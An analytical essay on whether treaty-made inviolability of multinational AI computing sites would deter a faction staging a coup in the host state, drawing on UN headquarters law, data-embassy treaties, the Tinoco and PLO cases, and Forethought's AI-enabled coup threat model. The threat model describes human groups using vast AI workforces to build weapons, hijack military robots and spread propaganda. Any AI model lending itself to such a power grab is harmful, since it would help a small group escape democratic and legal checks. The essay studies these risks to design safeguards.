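# Can treaty-based inviolability restrain a host regime that seizes power unlawfully?

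## Inviolable premises, unlawful seizures of power and the proposal for protected AI clusters

Inviolability is the rule of international law that forbids a state's authorities to enter, search or seize certain premises within its own borders without consent. It covers embassies and the offices of the United Nations and many other international organizations. The state where the premises stand is called the host state.

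Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would place very large computing sites under the ownership or supervision of several states, so that no single government could use them to take or entrench power. A protected AI cluster would be a site of this kind, located in a host state, whose premises a treaty made inviolable. The hardest test of the treaty would come if a group inside the host state was already breaking the constitution and wanted control of the computers. The rule itself might restrain that group, or the only restraint might be the consequences of breaking it: disobedience at home, lost recognition abroad, economic damage, and the reaction of allies.

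### What the rule forbids and what it demands

Section 3 of the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations (1946) begins, "The premises of the United Nations shall be inviolable." It also makes the organization's property immune from search, requisition, confiscation, expropriation and any other interference, whether by executive, administrative, judicial or legislative action. This breadth matters for a site full of expensive hardware, because a host that nationalized the chips by statute would breach section 3 even if its police never entered the premises.

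Article 22 of the *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (1961) gives the host state two duties toward embassies. Its agents may not enter without the consent of the head of the mission, and it must take "all appropriate steps" to protect the premises against intrusion and damage. Eileen Denza writes in her 2009 introductory note to the convention for the United Nations that the ban on entry applies even in an emergency or when the mission abuses its protection.

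A government can meet its duty not to enter by holding its own people back, but its duty to protect the premises requires police at the gate who will stop a mob, a militia or a mutinous battalion. During a coup those police may be divided or already taking orders from the plotters, so protection can collapse before anyone in office has decided to break a treaty. A faction could also exploit weak protection by letting an armed crowd in and then entering on the pretext of restoring order.

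The 1946 convention bans interference but contains no separate duty to protect. A headquarters agreement, the treaty between an international organization and its host state that fixes the legal status of premises and staff, can add one. Under section 9 of the *Agreement between the United Nations and the United States of America*, federal, state and local officers, including soldiers and police, may not enter the New York headquarters district on official duty without the Secretary-General's consent. The contents list in *11 UNTS 11* (1947), the treaty-series print of the same agreement, shows a separate article on police protection. UIA's *Convention on Privileges and Immunities of Specialized Agencies* (1988), an annotated reprint of the parallel convention for bodies such as the World Health Organization, describes that convention and the 1946 one as frequent models for later headquarters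 agreements. An international AI organization would probably copy them too.

None of this moves a border: the land under an embassy or a United Nations building remains the host's territory.

Denza attributes hosts' compliance partly to reciprocity. Every state both sends and receives diplomats, so its own envoys abroad are "in a sense hostages" to its good behaviour. International organizations govern no territory on which they could retaliate, and UIA notes that the diplomatic principle of reciprocity had to be modified for them. A protected AI cluster that belonged to an international organization would therefore lack one of the sanctions that keep embassies safe.

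### Coups, self-coups and de facto regimes

An unlawful seizure of power means taking or keeping control of a state in breach of its constitution. A coup is attempted by people outside the government, typically army officers, while a self-coup is carried out by those already in office using the state's own machinery. For example, a president might shut the legislature or stay on after losing an election. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organization Forethought, calls a self-coup an "executive coup".

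Until the group controls the state, it is a faction that others in the country may still stop. Once it runs the territory and the administration without lawful title, it is a de facto regime, whether or not it has won recognition, meaning other states' acceptance of it as the government entitled to act for the state. In the first hours, a faction has to worry about military units that have not yet taken sides, while a regime some months old worries more about loans and trade. The leader of a self-coup has an advantage at both stages because foreign governments already deal with that person as head of state and can continue to do so without making any decision.

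### What a faction could do with a large cluster

An AI cluster is a site with many specialized chips that train and run AI models. Training produces a model's weights, a very long list of numbers. Anyone who has the weights can run as many copies of the model as their chips can support.

Forethought names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the people most likely to plot a coup, and explains why computing power would help them. It estimates that by 2030 AI companies could have enough computing power to run millions or even billions of copies of a system that works around the clock, provided each copy needs no more computation than a human brain. A small group with sole access to such a workforce could design autonomous weapons without engineers who might alert the public, or hack military robots already in service and take control of them. It could also use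 the copies to produce propaganda, plan political strategy and find weak points in constitutional safeguards, and eventually to replace soldiers and officials whose loyalty was in doubt. The group would not need to match the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when these could keep other forces from intervening.

The argument depends on AI systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons development, cyber offence and strategic planning. Forethought said explicitly in April 2025 that such systems were far beyond those of the day. Two of its three risk factors also require governments and armies to have already deployed AI in their own ranks. The third, exclusive access, is directly relevant to a shared cluster. If a dozen governments use the same models, no faction in any of them gains much advantage, but seizing the building is one way to turn shared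 access into sole access.

A faction might also want to switch the machines off because its opponents were using them. It would then need only access to the premises, not the model weights or the engineers' cooperation.

### The January 2026 proposal

Forethought's recommendations to governments included avoiding a single centralized AI project unless other risks made one necessary, and making any such project coup-proof. The philosopher William MacAskill considered how to design one in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, which Forethought published on 26 January 2026. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. MacAskill wants a coalition of democracies to build it together, mainly to give the developers a monopoly that allows them to slow down and to limit the leading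 country's ability to become a dictatorship.

MacAskill's model is Intelsat, the intergovernmental satellite organization. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* treats it as proof that states can jointly build a commercial technology. Intelsat's definitive agreements took effect in 1973, and it was privatized in 2001. The founders of the AGI version would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with countries essential to the semiconductor supply chain. For this second group, MacAskill suggests the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

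Votes would be allocated by equity, with 52% going to the United States and 15% shared among the other founders. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that agree not to train frontier models on their own. Later investors could buy the remaining 23%, but companies among them would get no vote. Most questions need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, which include enforcing the treaty, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. A faction that controlled the American vote could therefore block any formal response by the project to the faction's own breach.

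Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding states. MacAskill also proposes that the data centres have remote shut-offs, which he calls kill switches, accessible to the leaders of all the founding members. If the engineering allows, the project would also encrypt the model weights and distribute the parts among the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed, or six of the nine he suggests. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the same text, suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing as a possible method. It splits a secret into shares so that a set number of holders can rebuild it, while any smaller number learn nothing.

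MacAskill says both safeguards are there "to guard against defection by the US", the main host, and gives the example of the United States taking full control of the data centres once AGI exists. The safeguards rely on hardware and cryptography. How well either would work during a seizure is a separate question, but MacAskill concedes in a footnote that the United States plausibly would not accept the shut-offs. He offers a milder variant, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy its own if it thinks that others are breaking the agreement.

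The most concrete plan for a multinational AI project identifies a takeover by the host as the thing to prevent, but does not rely on inviolability to prevent it. The plain-English draft treaty in the appendix fixes the 50% share of computing power on American territory and gives the organization ownership of the models, but has no clause on inviolable premises or immunities. This omission means little, since the draft also leaves out the shut-offs and the divided weights, and MacAskill describes the whole note as work in progress. Intelsat had a headquarters agreement with the United States, in force from November 1976, and diplomats negotiating a real AGI treaty would presumably ask for one too.

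### Data embassies and digital embassies

States have already given computers protected status on a small scale. On 20 June 2017, Estonia and Luxembourg signed a treaty under which Estonia keeps copies of critical government data on servers in Luxembourg. This arrangement is widely known as a data embassy. Estonia had suffered large cyberattacks in 2007 and wanted its state to keep functioning if its systems at home failed. The servers hold the land, population and business registers and the state gazette, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026).

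The name "data embassy" overstates the legal status that the treaty gives Estonia's data centre in Luxembourg. Euronews (2019) quoted Estonia's chief information officer as describing the server room as Estonian territory. The treaty has no such provision, and a Luxembourg parliamentary committee, in the Chambre des Députés' *Rapport de la Commission des Affaires étrangères et européennes* (2017), placed the centre on Luxembourg's territory. The Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation du „Agreement between the Grand Duchy* (2017), the bill that put the treaty before parliament, contains the treaty's full text and a government memorandum. According to the memorandum, the data centre is not an embassy in law, the Vienna Convention does not apply to it, and the agreement gives no immunity to any person.

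The treaty does give substantial protection. Article 3 makes the premises inviolable and bars all Luxembourg administrative, judicial, military and police officials from entering without Estonia's approval. Article 4 requires Luxembourg to give the premises the same level of protection it gives itself. The equipment is immune from legal process, and the data count as Estonian state archives.

Three features of the agreement would matter if a host turned hostile. Article 3 presumes Estonia's approval for entry "in case of fire or other emergencies" that call for immediate protective measures and could endanger safety. Embassies have no such exception. A political crisis differs from a fire, but the officer at the door would decide whether the exception applied, and people who seize power tend to declare emergencies. Article 8 sends disputes to three arbitrators. If one side refuses to appoint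 its member, the other must wait until three months after the request before it can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to step in, and by then a coup has usually succeeded or failed. The agreement also protects no persons, so the police could arrest a technician outside without entering the premises.

Article 10 of the agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg provides for political collapse in Estonia. If Luxembourg cannot identify Estonia's authorized representative after the agreement ends, it must guard the archives as it guards its own and hand them only to a legal representative of Estonia. No article deals with an unlawful change of government in Luxembourg. That omission is reasonable between two friendly members of the European Union, but it means the closest precedent for a protected AI cluster assumes a trustworthy host, which is the assumption in question.

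Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in July 2021, and by 2026 the idea had expanded from storage to computing. Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (2026) records that the Swiss State Secretary Alexandre Fasel, speaking at Davos on 20 January, called for the equivalent of a Vienna Convention for "digital embassies", though he found the term something of a misnomer. In May the World Economic Forum published a framework for such sites in its white paper *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026). It defines them as secure digital spaces in a host country where a guest's data and computing remain under the guest's jurisdiction.

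The white paper distinguishes premises covered by a bilateral treaty, as in Luxembourg, from those designated under the host's own statute. Bahrain has such a statute, and Saudi Arabia has drafted one that would create three types of hub, ranging from sites exclusively under the guest country's law to shared facilities where foreign workloads run under foreign legal authority. The World Economic Forum notes that a statute can be put in place faster than a treaty. It is also quicker to undo, since a regime that rules by decree can repeal a domestic law without any other state's agreement. The white paper lists armed conflict, sanctions, cyberattacks and natural disasters among the dangers that governments should assess, but not an unlawful seizure of power in the host state.

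### The question in exact form

A protected AI cluster would differ from an ordinary data centre in many ways at once. It would have foreign owners, probably foreign staff, perhaps remote shut-offs, and the attention of several governments. If a faction left such a site alone, any of these might be the reason, and the treaty might have contributed nothing. To isolate the effect of the legal status one has to compare the same site with itself: the same chips, guards, owners and shut-offs, and the same faction, with its attempt on power already under way. The only difference is that in one case a treaty makes the premises inviolable and in the other it does not. The effect of inviolability is then

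P(seizure | site without inviolability) − P(seizure | same site with inviolability),

where P stands for probability. Reactions to the breach must stay free to vary between the two cases. If soldiers refuse an order because the building is inviolable, or an ally imposes sanctions that it would not have imposed over an ordinary warehouse, that is the legal status at work, and it belongs in the difference. Such reactions make up the breach cost, the loss that the faction suffers for violating the premises over and above what the seizure of power costs it anyway. Holding all else equal, then, how much less likely is seizure because the site is inviolable?

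## What the treaty still requires after the constitution has been broken

Under international law, breaking the constitution does not void the treaties made under it. The state is the party to the headquarters agreement, and it continues to exist after a coup, whoever governs it.

### The state outlives its government

The leading case comes from Costa Rica. In January 1917 Federico Tinoco, the secretary of war, used the army and navy to overthrow President Alfredo González. He held and won an election by some 61,000 votes to 259, replaced the constitution of 1871 and governed until August 1919, when he left for Europe. The restored government then passed a law annulling his government's contracts and large-denomination banknotes. Britain objected on behalf of the Royal Bank of Canada, which held 998,000 colones in those notes, and an oil company with a concession from Tinoco's government.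 The two governments submitted the dispute to William Howard Taft, Chief Justice of the United States, as sole arbitrator.

Costa Rica argued that Tinoco could not have bound the country because his rule violated the constitution. Taft rejected this in his award, reprinted in the United Nations' *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims* (1923). He reasoned that if a government had to conform to the old constitution before its acts counted abroad, no revolution could produce a government. He asked instead whether Tinoco had controlled the country, with no rival government on its soil, and had done the ordinary work of governing. Tinoco had done both for two years. Costa Rica also pointed out that the United States, Britain, France and Italy had never recognized him, though twenty other states had. Taft treated recognition as evidence of control, and gave a refusal to recognize a regime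 less weight when it expressed disapproval of how the regime had come to power.

Taft relied on the jurist John Bassett Moore, who wrote that when a government changes, "the nation remains, with rights and obligations unimpaired". The Tinoco case concerned what a lawful government inherits from a usurper, but the principle also covers what a usurper inherits from a lawful government, which is the question a protected AI cluster raises. Taft also quoted the scholar Edwin Borchard, who wrote that a de facto government takes over the debts of the government it displaced and passes its own debts on to its successor. A regime that seizes power therefore inherits the headquarters agreement along with the treasury and the army.

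Britain won on the principle but lost most of the money it claimed. The bank had paid $200,000 to Tinoco and his brother as their rule collapsed, and Taft held that the state owed nothing for this because the money was plainly for the private expenses of two men going into exile. He gave the bank only a mortgage that Costa Rica had obtained on the brother's estate. The oil concession was invalid under Tinoco's own constitution because only one chamber had approved its tax exemptions, which needed the approval of the whole Congress. The award came four years after the regime fell. The owners of a seized cluster would keep their claim however many times the government changed, but they would have to prove every element of it and wait for an award.

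### Why new decrees do not help

People who seize power usually issue laws of their own, and a regime might declare an emergency, suspend the constitution or repeal the statute that gave the premises their status before any soldier reached the cluster. It could not use these measures as a defence, because Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) bars a party from invoking its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. A parallel convention of 1986 restates the rule for treaties with international organizations. In its April 1988 advisory opinion, *Applicability of the Obligation to Arbitrate Under Section 21*, the International Court of Justice traced the principle to an 1872 arbitration between Britain and the United States.

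A regime's lawyers might also invoke two other articles of the 1969 convention. Article 46 lets a state treat its consent to a treaty as invalid if that consent manifestly violated a fundamental domestic rule about who may conclude treaties. A regime might therefore claim that the old parliament never properly approved the cluster. The owners can forestall this claim by insisting on a recorded vote before they install anything. Article 62 allows withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the change was unforeseen and radically transforms the duties still to be performed. A change of government does not radically transform the duty to stay out of a building. And if the parties wrote the treaty with coups in mind, the regime would struggle to argue that a coup was unforeseen.

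### Whose breach it is

The state still owes the duty, but lawyers treat whether the armed men at the gate were acting for the state as a separate question, called attribution. The standard rules are in the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts regularly rely on them.

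Under article 4, the conduct of any state organ is the conduct of the state, whether the organ is a president, a parliament or a police constable. Under article 7, this holds even when the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, as long as it acts in its official capacity. So if a president carrying out a self-coup sends police into the cluster, that is the conduct of the state, even though the constitution forbade the order. The state is in breach as soon as the police enter, and it remains liable even if the president loses power the next day.

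A coup from outside the government depends more on who wins. Article 10 attributes the conduct of an insurrectional movement to the state if the movement becomes the new government, including what it did during the struggle. A victorious faction cannot plead that it was only a band of rebels when it broke in. (A regime can also make a crowd's act its own by endorsing it, as the International Court of Justice held of Iran in the Tehran embassy case.)

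If the faction loses, the state is not normally responsible for the rebels' entry, but it is responsible for any failure of its own to protect the premises. Section 16 of the New York headquarters agreement requires "due diligence", and a government that was fighting to survive and had no loyal police to spare might well have met that standard.

Mutinous officers are hard to classify under this scheme. A colonel who was a state organ in the morning may be a rebel by the time he leads his battalion to the gate. If he used his rank and the state's weapons to get past the guards, the owners could rely on article 7. The restored government would reply that a man fighting the state does not act in its name. I doubt a tribunal would find this easy, and the answer might depend on whether he presented the entry as an official order.

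The rules also determine who pays, which limits how far they can deter. A winning faction would pay with public money and could delay payment for years. A losing faction owes nothing under these articles, though its members may face criminal trial at home. After a failed self-coup, the people who defeated it have to pay.

### Removing the protection without entering

A regime could instead leave the building alone and remove its protection, formally by denouncing the treaty, which means giving notice that it is ending it. The New York agreement, printed in full in the UN General Assembly's *Resolutions Adopted on the Reports of the Sixth Committee* (1947), does not give the United States that option. Under sections 23 and 24, only the United Nations can decide to move its seat, and the agreement ends only if the seat leaves the country.

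Other hosts do have a way out, and the main authority on how they may use it is the International Court of Justice's *Interpretation of the Agreement of 25 March 1951* (1980). In the tense period after the Camp David agreement of September 1978, a committee of the World Health Organization's (WHO) members in the region recommended moving its regional office from Alexandria to Amman. The WHO asked the court whether section 37 of its agreement with Egypt governed such a move. That section, as the court quoted it, lets either party request a revision and, if a year of negotiation fails, denounce the agreement on two years' notice.

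The court did not decide whether section 37 applied. It held by twelve votes to one that a host and an organization owe each other good faith either way, and that they must therefore consult about the conditions of a move and negotiate an orderly transfer. The party that wants the move must also give reasonable notice. How much notice is reasonable depends on the circumstances. The court took some guidance from section 37 and from article 56 of the 1969 convention, which requires at least twelve months where a right to denounce a treaty is only implied.

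In that case the pressure to leave came from within the organization, and Egypt wanted the office to stay. The duties are mutual, so a host that wanted an organization gone would owe the same consultation and notice, but the court did not have to consider a host that also wanted to keep the equipment. The court did observe that the WHO would need its full privileges and immunities until the transfer was complete. If the same rule applied to a cluster, the owners would have months to delete the model weights and ship out the chips. Lawful denunciation is therefore of little use to a regime that wants the machines, though it would suit one that only wanted them off its territory.

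The judges also said that drafters of host agreements should take more care over termination clauses. Some of the agreements before them required a year's notice and others six months. If a cluster treaty did not specify a notice period, a regime with troops outside the cluster could dispute how much notice was reasonable.

A host can also make premises useless while they remain formally inviolable. Section 17 of the New York agreement obliges the American authorities to use their powers to keep the premises supplied with electricity, water and other services, and to treat the United Nations' needs in a shortage as equal to those of essential government agencies. Deliberately cutting off the electricity would breach that duty, but a faction that only wanted to deny the cluster to its opponents could cut the supply at a substation and blame the fighting.

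Staff are exposed as well, because Section 13 of the agreement allows the United States to expel people who abuse their right of residence through activities outside their official duties. The Secretary of State must approve any expulsion and must first consult the Secretary-General or the member state concerned, but a regime that controlled the State Department could give the approval at once and treat the consultation as a formality.

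A security clause would help a faction's lawyers most. When Congress approved the New York agreement, it added that nothing in the agreement should weaken the right of the United States to safeguard its own security. In *The National Security of the United States as the Host State*, the legal scholar Zoller (1989) found that most hosts have reserved such a right, and cited agreements made by Switzerland, Austria, Canada and Italy. She considered the American clause's validity settled, but not its scope. In her view, the United Nations Charter guarantees the immunities that the organization needs to do its work, and the clause cannot reduce them. An AI organization outside the United Nations would lack that guarantee unless its own treaty provided it. If the treaty had a security clause but no such guarantee, a faction could present its entry as a dispute over what the treaty allows.

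### Immunities that one signature can cancel

In the United States, where MacAskill's plan would put half of the computing power, much depends on the source of an immunity. The International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 lets the President designate, by executive order, organizations in which the country takes part, which makes their property immune from search and confiscation and their archives inviolable. It also lets the President withdraw or limit any of these immunities, and revoke the designation at any time, for abuse or any other reason. Section 8(b), which Zoller quotes, lets the Secretary of State end an individual's benefits under the Act by finding that person's presence undesirable and allowing a reasonable time to leave.

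The leader of an American self-coup could thus cancel a cluster's statutory protection with one signature, and the officers sent to search it would be acting under an order that was valid on its face. If the immunities rested on the Act alone, cancelling them would not breach any treaty, and foreign governments would lose their clearest ground for complaint.

Immunities that rest on a treaty are harder to remove. An executive order under the 1945 Act cannot repeal the New York agreement, or the 1946 convention on the United Nations' immunities, which the United States joined in 1970. Congress can override both in domestic law, because American courts apply whichever is later when a statute and a treaty conflict. The United States would still be bound by both treaties under international law, so a federal court could find a raid lawful even though it breached them.

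Presidents have also ended treaties without asking Congress. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to President Carter's termination of the defence treaty with Taiwan. But Carter had given the year's notice that the treaty required, and a year would be far too long for a president in the middle of a self-coup. Of the two foundations, only the treaty forces a hostile president either to wait or to breach it openly.

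### The PLO mission dispute, in weeks

Congress used the later-statute rule against the New York agreement in 1987. The Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) had kept an observer mission in Manhattan since 1974, when the General Assembly invited the PLO to take part in its sessions. The Anti-Terrorism Act of 1987 banned PLO offices anywhere in the United States. The State Department opposed closing the mission, and the Secretary of State said closure would violate the agreement, which obliges the United States to let the United Nations' invitees come and go. President Reagan nevertheless signed the Act, which was part of a larger foreign affairs bill.

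| Date | Step | Weeks after signature |
|---|---|---|
| 22 December 1987 | Reagan signs the Act, to take effect in 90 days | 0 |
| 14 January 1988 | The Secretary-General invokes the agreement's arbitration clause | 3 |
| 2 March | The General Assembly asks the International Court of Justice for an opinion | 10 |
| 11 March | The Attorney General announces that he must close the mission | 11 |
| 22 March | The Justice Department sues the mission in New York | 13 |
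| 26 April | The International Court of Justice gives its opinion | 18 |
| 29 June | The federal district court rules for the mission | 27 |

The Attorney General wrote to the mission that Congress had the authority to override treaties for the purposes of domestic law, that it had done so, and that he had to enforce its decision. He did not claim that the closure complied with the agreement, and his department refused to take part in any arbitration. The International Court of Justice held unanimously that the United States was obliged to arbitrate, and left the arbitrators to decide whether closing the mission would break the agreement. The Court treated the request as urgent but still took eight weeks to rule, and the arbitration never took place.

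Judge Edmund Palmieri of the federal district court in Manhattan kept the mission open. He held that the Act did not apply to it because Congress had not clearly stated that it meant to override the headquarters agreement. He noted that the Act applied notwithstanding any contrary "law" but did not mention treaties. The government chose not to appeal. The treaty had an effect because it gave the court a reason to read the statute narrowly. A statute that named the mission and the agreement would probably have closed the office.

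The process took 27 weeks, whereas a coup may be over in 27 hours. It also depended on the restraint of the United States, which had promised to take no action against the mission while the case was pending. Nobody tried to enter the mission by force, and it was outside the inviolable headquarters district. The dispute shows how a law-abiding host behaves when its legislature and its treaty conflict, which is a much easier test of the treaty than a faction seizing power would be.

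Courts can move faster than this. In March 1999 the International Court of Justice took about a day to order the United States to do everything it could to prevent the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German national, while the court considered Germany's case, but Arizona executed him the day the order was issued.

### A standard without a guard

Even without enforcement, the treaty changes the legal position of everyone who deals with the faction. Under general international law, a state may expropriate foreign property for a public purpose if it does not discriminate and pays compensation. A regime that seized an ordinary foreign-owned data centre could claim to be doing this, and the dispute would be about how much it owed. If a treaty makes the premises inviolable, entering them is itself unlawful, and offering payment does not change that. The owners can claim against the state under whatever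 government follows. The 2001 articles also allow injured states to take countermeasures to make the wrongdoer stop. These are acts that would otherwise be unlawful, such as freezing state assets or suspending a trade agreement.

The treaty's requirements cannot physically protect the premises. The host's police may already be taking the faction's orders, and the International Court of Justice has no officers to send. A sceptic may conclude that the treaty matters only to historians and to lawyers handling claims.

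The reply is that international rules seldom enforce themselves, and that other people act on clear standards. An army captain, a central banker and an allied foreign minister may each have an hour to decide how to respond and no way to consult the others. All three can learn from a news report whether troops went in without consent, while the constitutional merits of the coup may take weeks to argue. The PLO dispute offers some support for this. American diplomats had already conceded the point when the General Assembly backed the Secretary-General's reading of the agreement by 143 votes to 1, and a judge then relied on the agreement to limit a statute. But all of them were secure in their posts and had months to act.

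The standard also depends on clear drafting. If the treaty presumed consent in emergencies, as the Luxembourg agreement does, or had a security clause like the American one, a faction could dispute whether it had entered without permission. It could do the same if the treaty left unclear who may give consent and a frightened site manager was willing to sign. A cluster treaty could prevent this by omitting both clauses and allowing only a named official outside the host state to give consent.

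## The faction's calculation: when one more breach costs little

A clear standard restrains people only if breaking it costs them something, and a faction in the middle of a coup has already accepted a great deal of risk. The sceptic's argument has four steps:

1. The faction is already breaking the highest law of its own state.
2. If it fails, it already faces the gravest punishments that the state can impose.
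3. People who have accepted both will not stop at one more rule or one more penalty.
4. A treaty that makes the cluster inviolable therefore adds no restraint.

The closest published parallel concerns a different added penalty, trial before an international criminal tribunal. The legal scholars Ku and Nzelibe (2006) asked whether the threat of such a trial deters atrocities. They used participants in African coups as a proxy for the tribunals' likely defendants and recorded what happened to 785 of them between 1955 and 2003. Of the 279 who took part in failed coups, 35% died by execution, by murder or in prison. Another 22% were imprisoned, 5% went into exile or were tried in absentia, and 16% were arrested with no recorded outcome. Ku and Nzelibe concluded that international tribunals would add little to the risks plotters already faced at home, because the tribunals cannot impose the death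 penalty and try few of the people they could. A sceptic would argue that an inviolability clause also adds little to those risks.

Ku and Nzelibe warned that their data were descriptive and could not show that plotters never respond to such threats. Their method probably also overstates the danger to plotters, because they recorded the worst fate when participants in the same coup met different ones.

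### Factions choose which rules to break

Factions that seize power unlawfully choose which rules to break, contrary to the sceptic's view that other rules lose their hold after the first breach. A leader who has shut the parliament still needs judges to enforce contracts and officials to collect taxes. The political scientists John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright, who compile a dataset of coups, wrote in Asia Times that only about one self-coup leader in five suspends or annuls the constitution. In democracies, over half of self-coup attempts target the courts or the legislature, and around 40% aim to undermine an election or keep its winner out of office. *Coups and Constitutional Change* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2026) reports only a 42% chance of a new constitution even after a successful coup.

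This selectivity gives the cluster's owners limited reassurance. Factions break the rules that keep them from power, and a treaty that denied them useful computers would be one of those rules. But a faction that chooses which rules to break is presumably weighing the consequences of each breach, and it may avoid one that would do it too much harm.

Entering the cluster could seriously hurt the faction because it would offend people whom the coup itself does not. A coup's direct victims are domestic legislators, judges and voters, and foreign governments often call it an internal matter and wait to see who wins. Under MacAskill's plan, however, Japan and the Netherlands might be part-owners of a cluster on American soil. Either might respond to an American self-coup by expressing concern and continuing to trade, but soldiers who took over the server halls would be seizing property it partly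 owned. The seizure might also alienate some of the faction's own supporters, who could despise the parliament and still value the alliance.

### Why a maximum penalty stops deterring

Marginal deterrence is a penalty's power to prevent a further offence by someone who already faces punishment for others. In *Of Crimes and Punishments*, the eighteenth-century Milanese jurist Beccaria argued that it depends on the difference between penalties. If two crimes of unequal harm carry the same punishment, he wrote, "there is nothing to deter men from committing the greater" whenever it brings a greater advantage. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler 1974, first published 1970) gives the example of a thief who would lose his hand for taking five dollars and so might as well take $5,000. Marginal deterrence, Stigler argues, requires expected punishment to rise with the size of the crime at least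 as fast as the expected gain does.

A penalty already at its maximum cannot deter a further crime, because it cannot be increased. Beccaria ranked crimes that tend directly to dissolve society as the most serious, and a coup is one of them. If a coup is already punishable by death or life imprisonment, its plotters face no heavier sentence for also breaking into a data centre.

The former South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol is a current example. In February 2026 a Seoul district court sentenced him to life for leading an insurrection through his declaration of martial law in December 2024. In July the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence in a related case (ABC News, *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026). On 4 December an appeals court reduced another sentence, for sending drones into North Korea to create a pretext for martial law, from 30 years to 23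 (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, 2026). That reduction makes little practical difference while the life sentence stands. It would matter if a higher court overturned the life sentence, so an extra penalty still has some value in case the main charge fails.

Stigler added that states pursue graver crimes harder, so a further offence can also raise the chance of being caught. This hardly affects the leader of a failed coup, whose name everyone knows, but it could affect a lieutenant who hoped to return to barracks unnoticed, if the cameras at the gate had recorded his face.

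The claim that plotters already face the gravest penalties is also only partly true. Chin and Wright's *Bolsonaro Joins a Rogues' Gallery of Coup Plotters*, published by Portside, reports that most leaders of failed coups survive and cites an estimate that 40% of conspirators get off relatively lightly. Leaders of failed self-coups in democracies are most often impeached and removed. Brazil's Jair Bolsonaro was sentenced to 27 years and three months in September 2025, but Hugo Chávez, jailed for a failed coup in 1992, won Venezuela's presidency six years later. Punishment this uneven leaves a host state room to make entering a protected cluster a separate crime with a long sentence. The state could also promise leniency to plotters who stay out of the cluster, though that would make the coup itself less risky.

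The larger problem with the sceptic's argument is that the heavy penalties fall on those whose coups fail. In Ku and Nzelibe's data, 1% of the 136 participants in successful coups died at the time, and none went to prison or into exile. Some of the winners met violent ends later, as Samuel Doe did in Liberia and Thomas Sankara in Burkina Faso. But a winning faction faces almost no punishment at first, which leaves outsiders ample room to add to it.

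### When seizing the cluster pays

A simple model can combine these penalties. It starts when the attempt on power is already under way and asks only whether to seize the cluster as well. The terms are:

- p₀ and p₁, the chances that the seizure of power succeeds without the cluster and with it
- V, the gain from winning, and L, the loss from failing
- C, the breach cost if outsiders impose it on a winning faction, and q, the chance that they do
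- F, the extra punishment for the breach if the faction loses

If the faction leaves the cluster alone, its expected payoff is

p₀V − (1 − p₀)L.

If it seizes the cluster, the payoff is

p₁(V − qC) − (1 − p₁)(L + F).

Subtracting the first expression from the second and collecting terms shows that seizure pays when

(p₁ − p₀)(V + L) > p₁qC + (1 − p₁)F.

The left side is the improvement in the faction's odds multiplied by everything at stake, because a faction that wins gains V and avoids L. The right side is the expected penalty for the breach. The sceptic in effect assumes that F is close to zero, which may well be true of the leaders. For the treaty to add nothing, qC would also have to be close to zero.

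In an illustrative case, V and L are both 100, F is 0, C is 30 and p₀ is 0.5. Only p₀ is based on data. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts between 1945 and early 2026, a success rate of 54%.

Suppose first that the cluster is only slightly useful and raises the chance of success to 0.55. The gain from seizing it is 0.05 × 200 = 10. If outsiders are 50% likely to respond (q = 0.5), the expected breach cost is 0.55 × 0.5 × 30 = 8.25, so the faction seizes the cluster. If they are 90% likely to respond, the cost rises to 14.85, so the faction refrains.

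Suppose the cluster raises the chance of success to 0.8. The gain is then 60, while the expected breach cost is only 21.6, even with q at 0.9. C would have to exceed about 83, or five-sixths of the value of ruling the country, to stop this faction. The table gives the C needed at several levels of the cluster's usefulness.

| Chance of success with the cluster | Gain from seizing it | Breach cost needed if q = 0.5 | Breach cost needed if q = 0.9 |
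|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 10 | 36 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 67 | 37 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 114 | 63 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 150 | 83 |

The same numbers can show the effect of the legal status. Foreign governments would probably object to the seizure of an ordinary foreign-owned data centre too. Suppose they would punish that seizure half the time, but nine times in ten if a treaty made the site inviolable. If the cluster adds five percentage points to the faction's odds, the faction would seize it without the treaty but not with it. If the cluster adds thirty, the treaty raises the expected cost of seizure from 12 to 21.6, but the gain is 60, so the faction seizes it either way. Breach costs can therefore protect a marginally useful site, but they offer little protection to a decisive one.

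The real values of C and q depend on recognition, economic damage and how allies react. Disobedience lowers p₁, because a cluster that soldiers refuse to enter, or that engineers refuse to run, would add little to the faction's chances.

### Confident factions and desperate ones

In the model, outsiders impose C only on a faction that wins, so their threat weakens as the faction's prospects get worse. Suppose entering a cluster adds five percentage points to the faction's chance of winning, with C at 30 and q at 0.9. If that chance would rise from 0.8 to 0.85, the faction gains 10 but faces an expected cost of 22.95, so it stays out. If the chance would rise from 0.2 to 0.25, the gain is still 10 but the expected cost is only 6.75, so it goes in. A faction might therefore leave the cluster alone on the first night and send troops in on the second, once the attempt had begun to fail.

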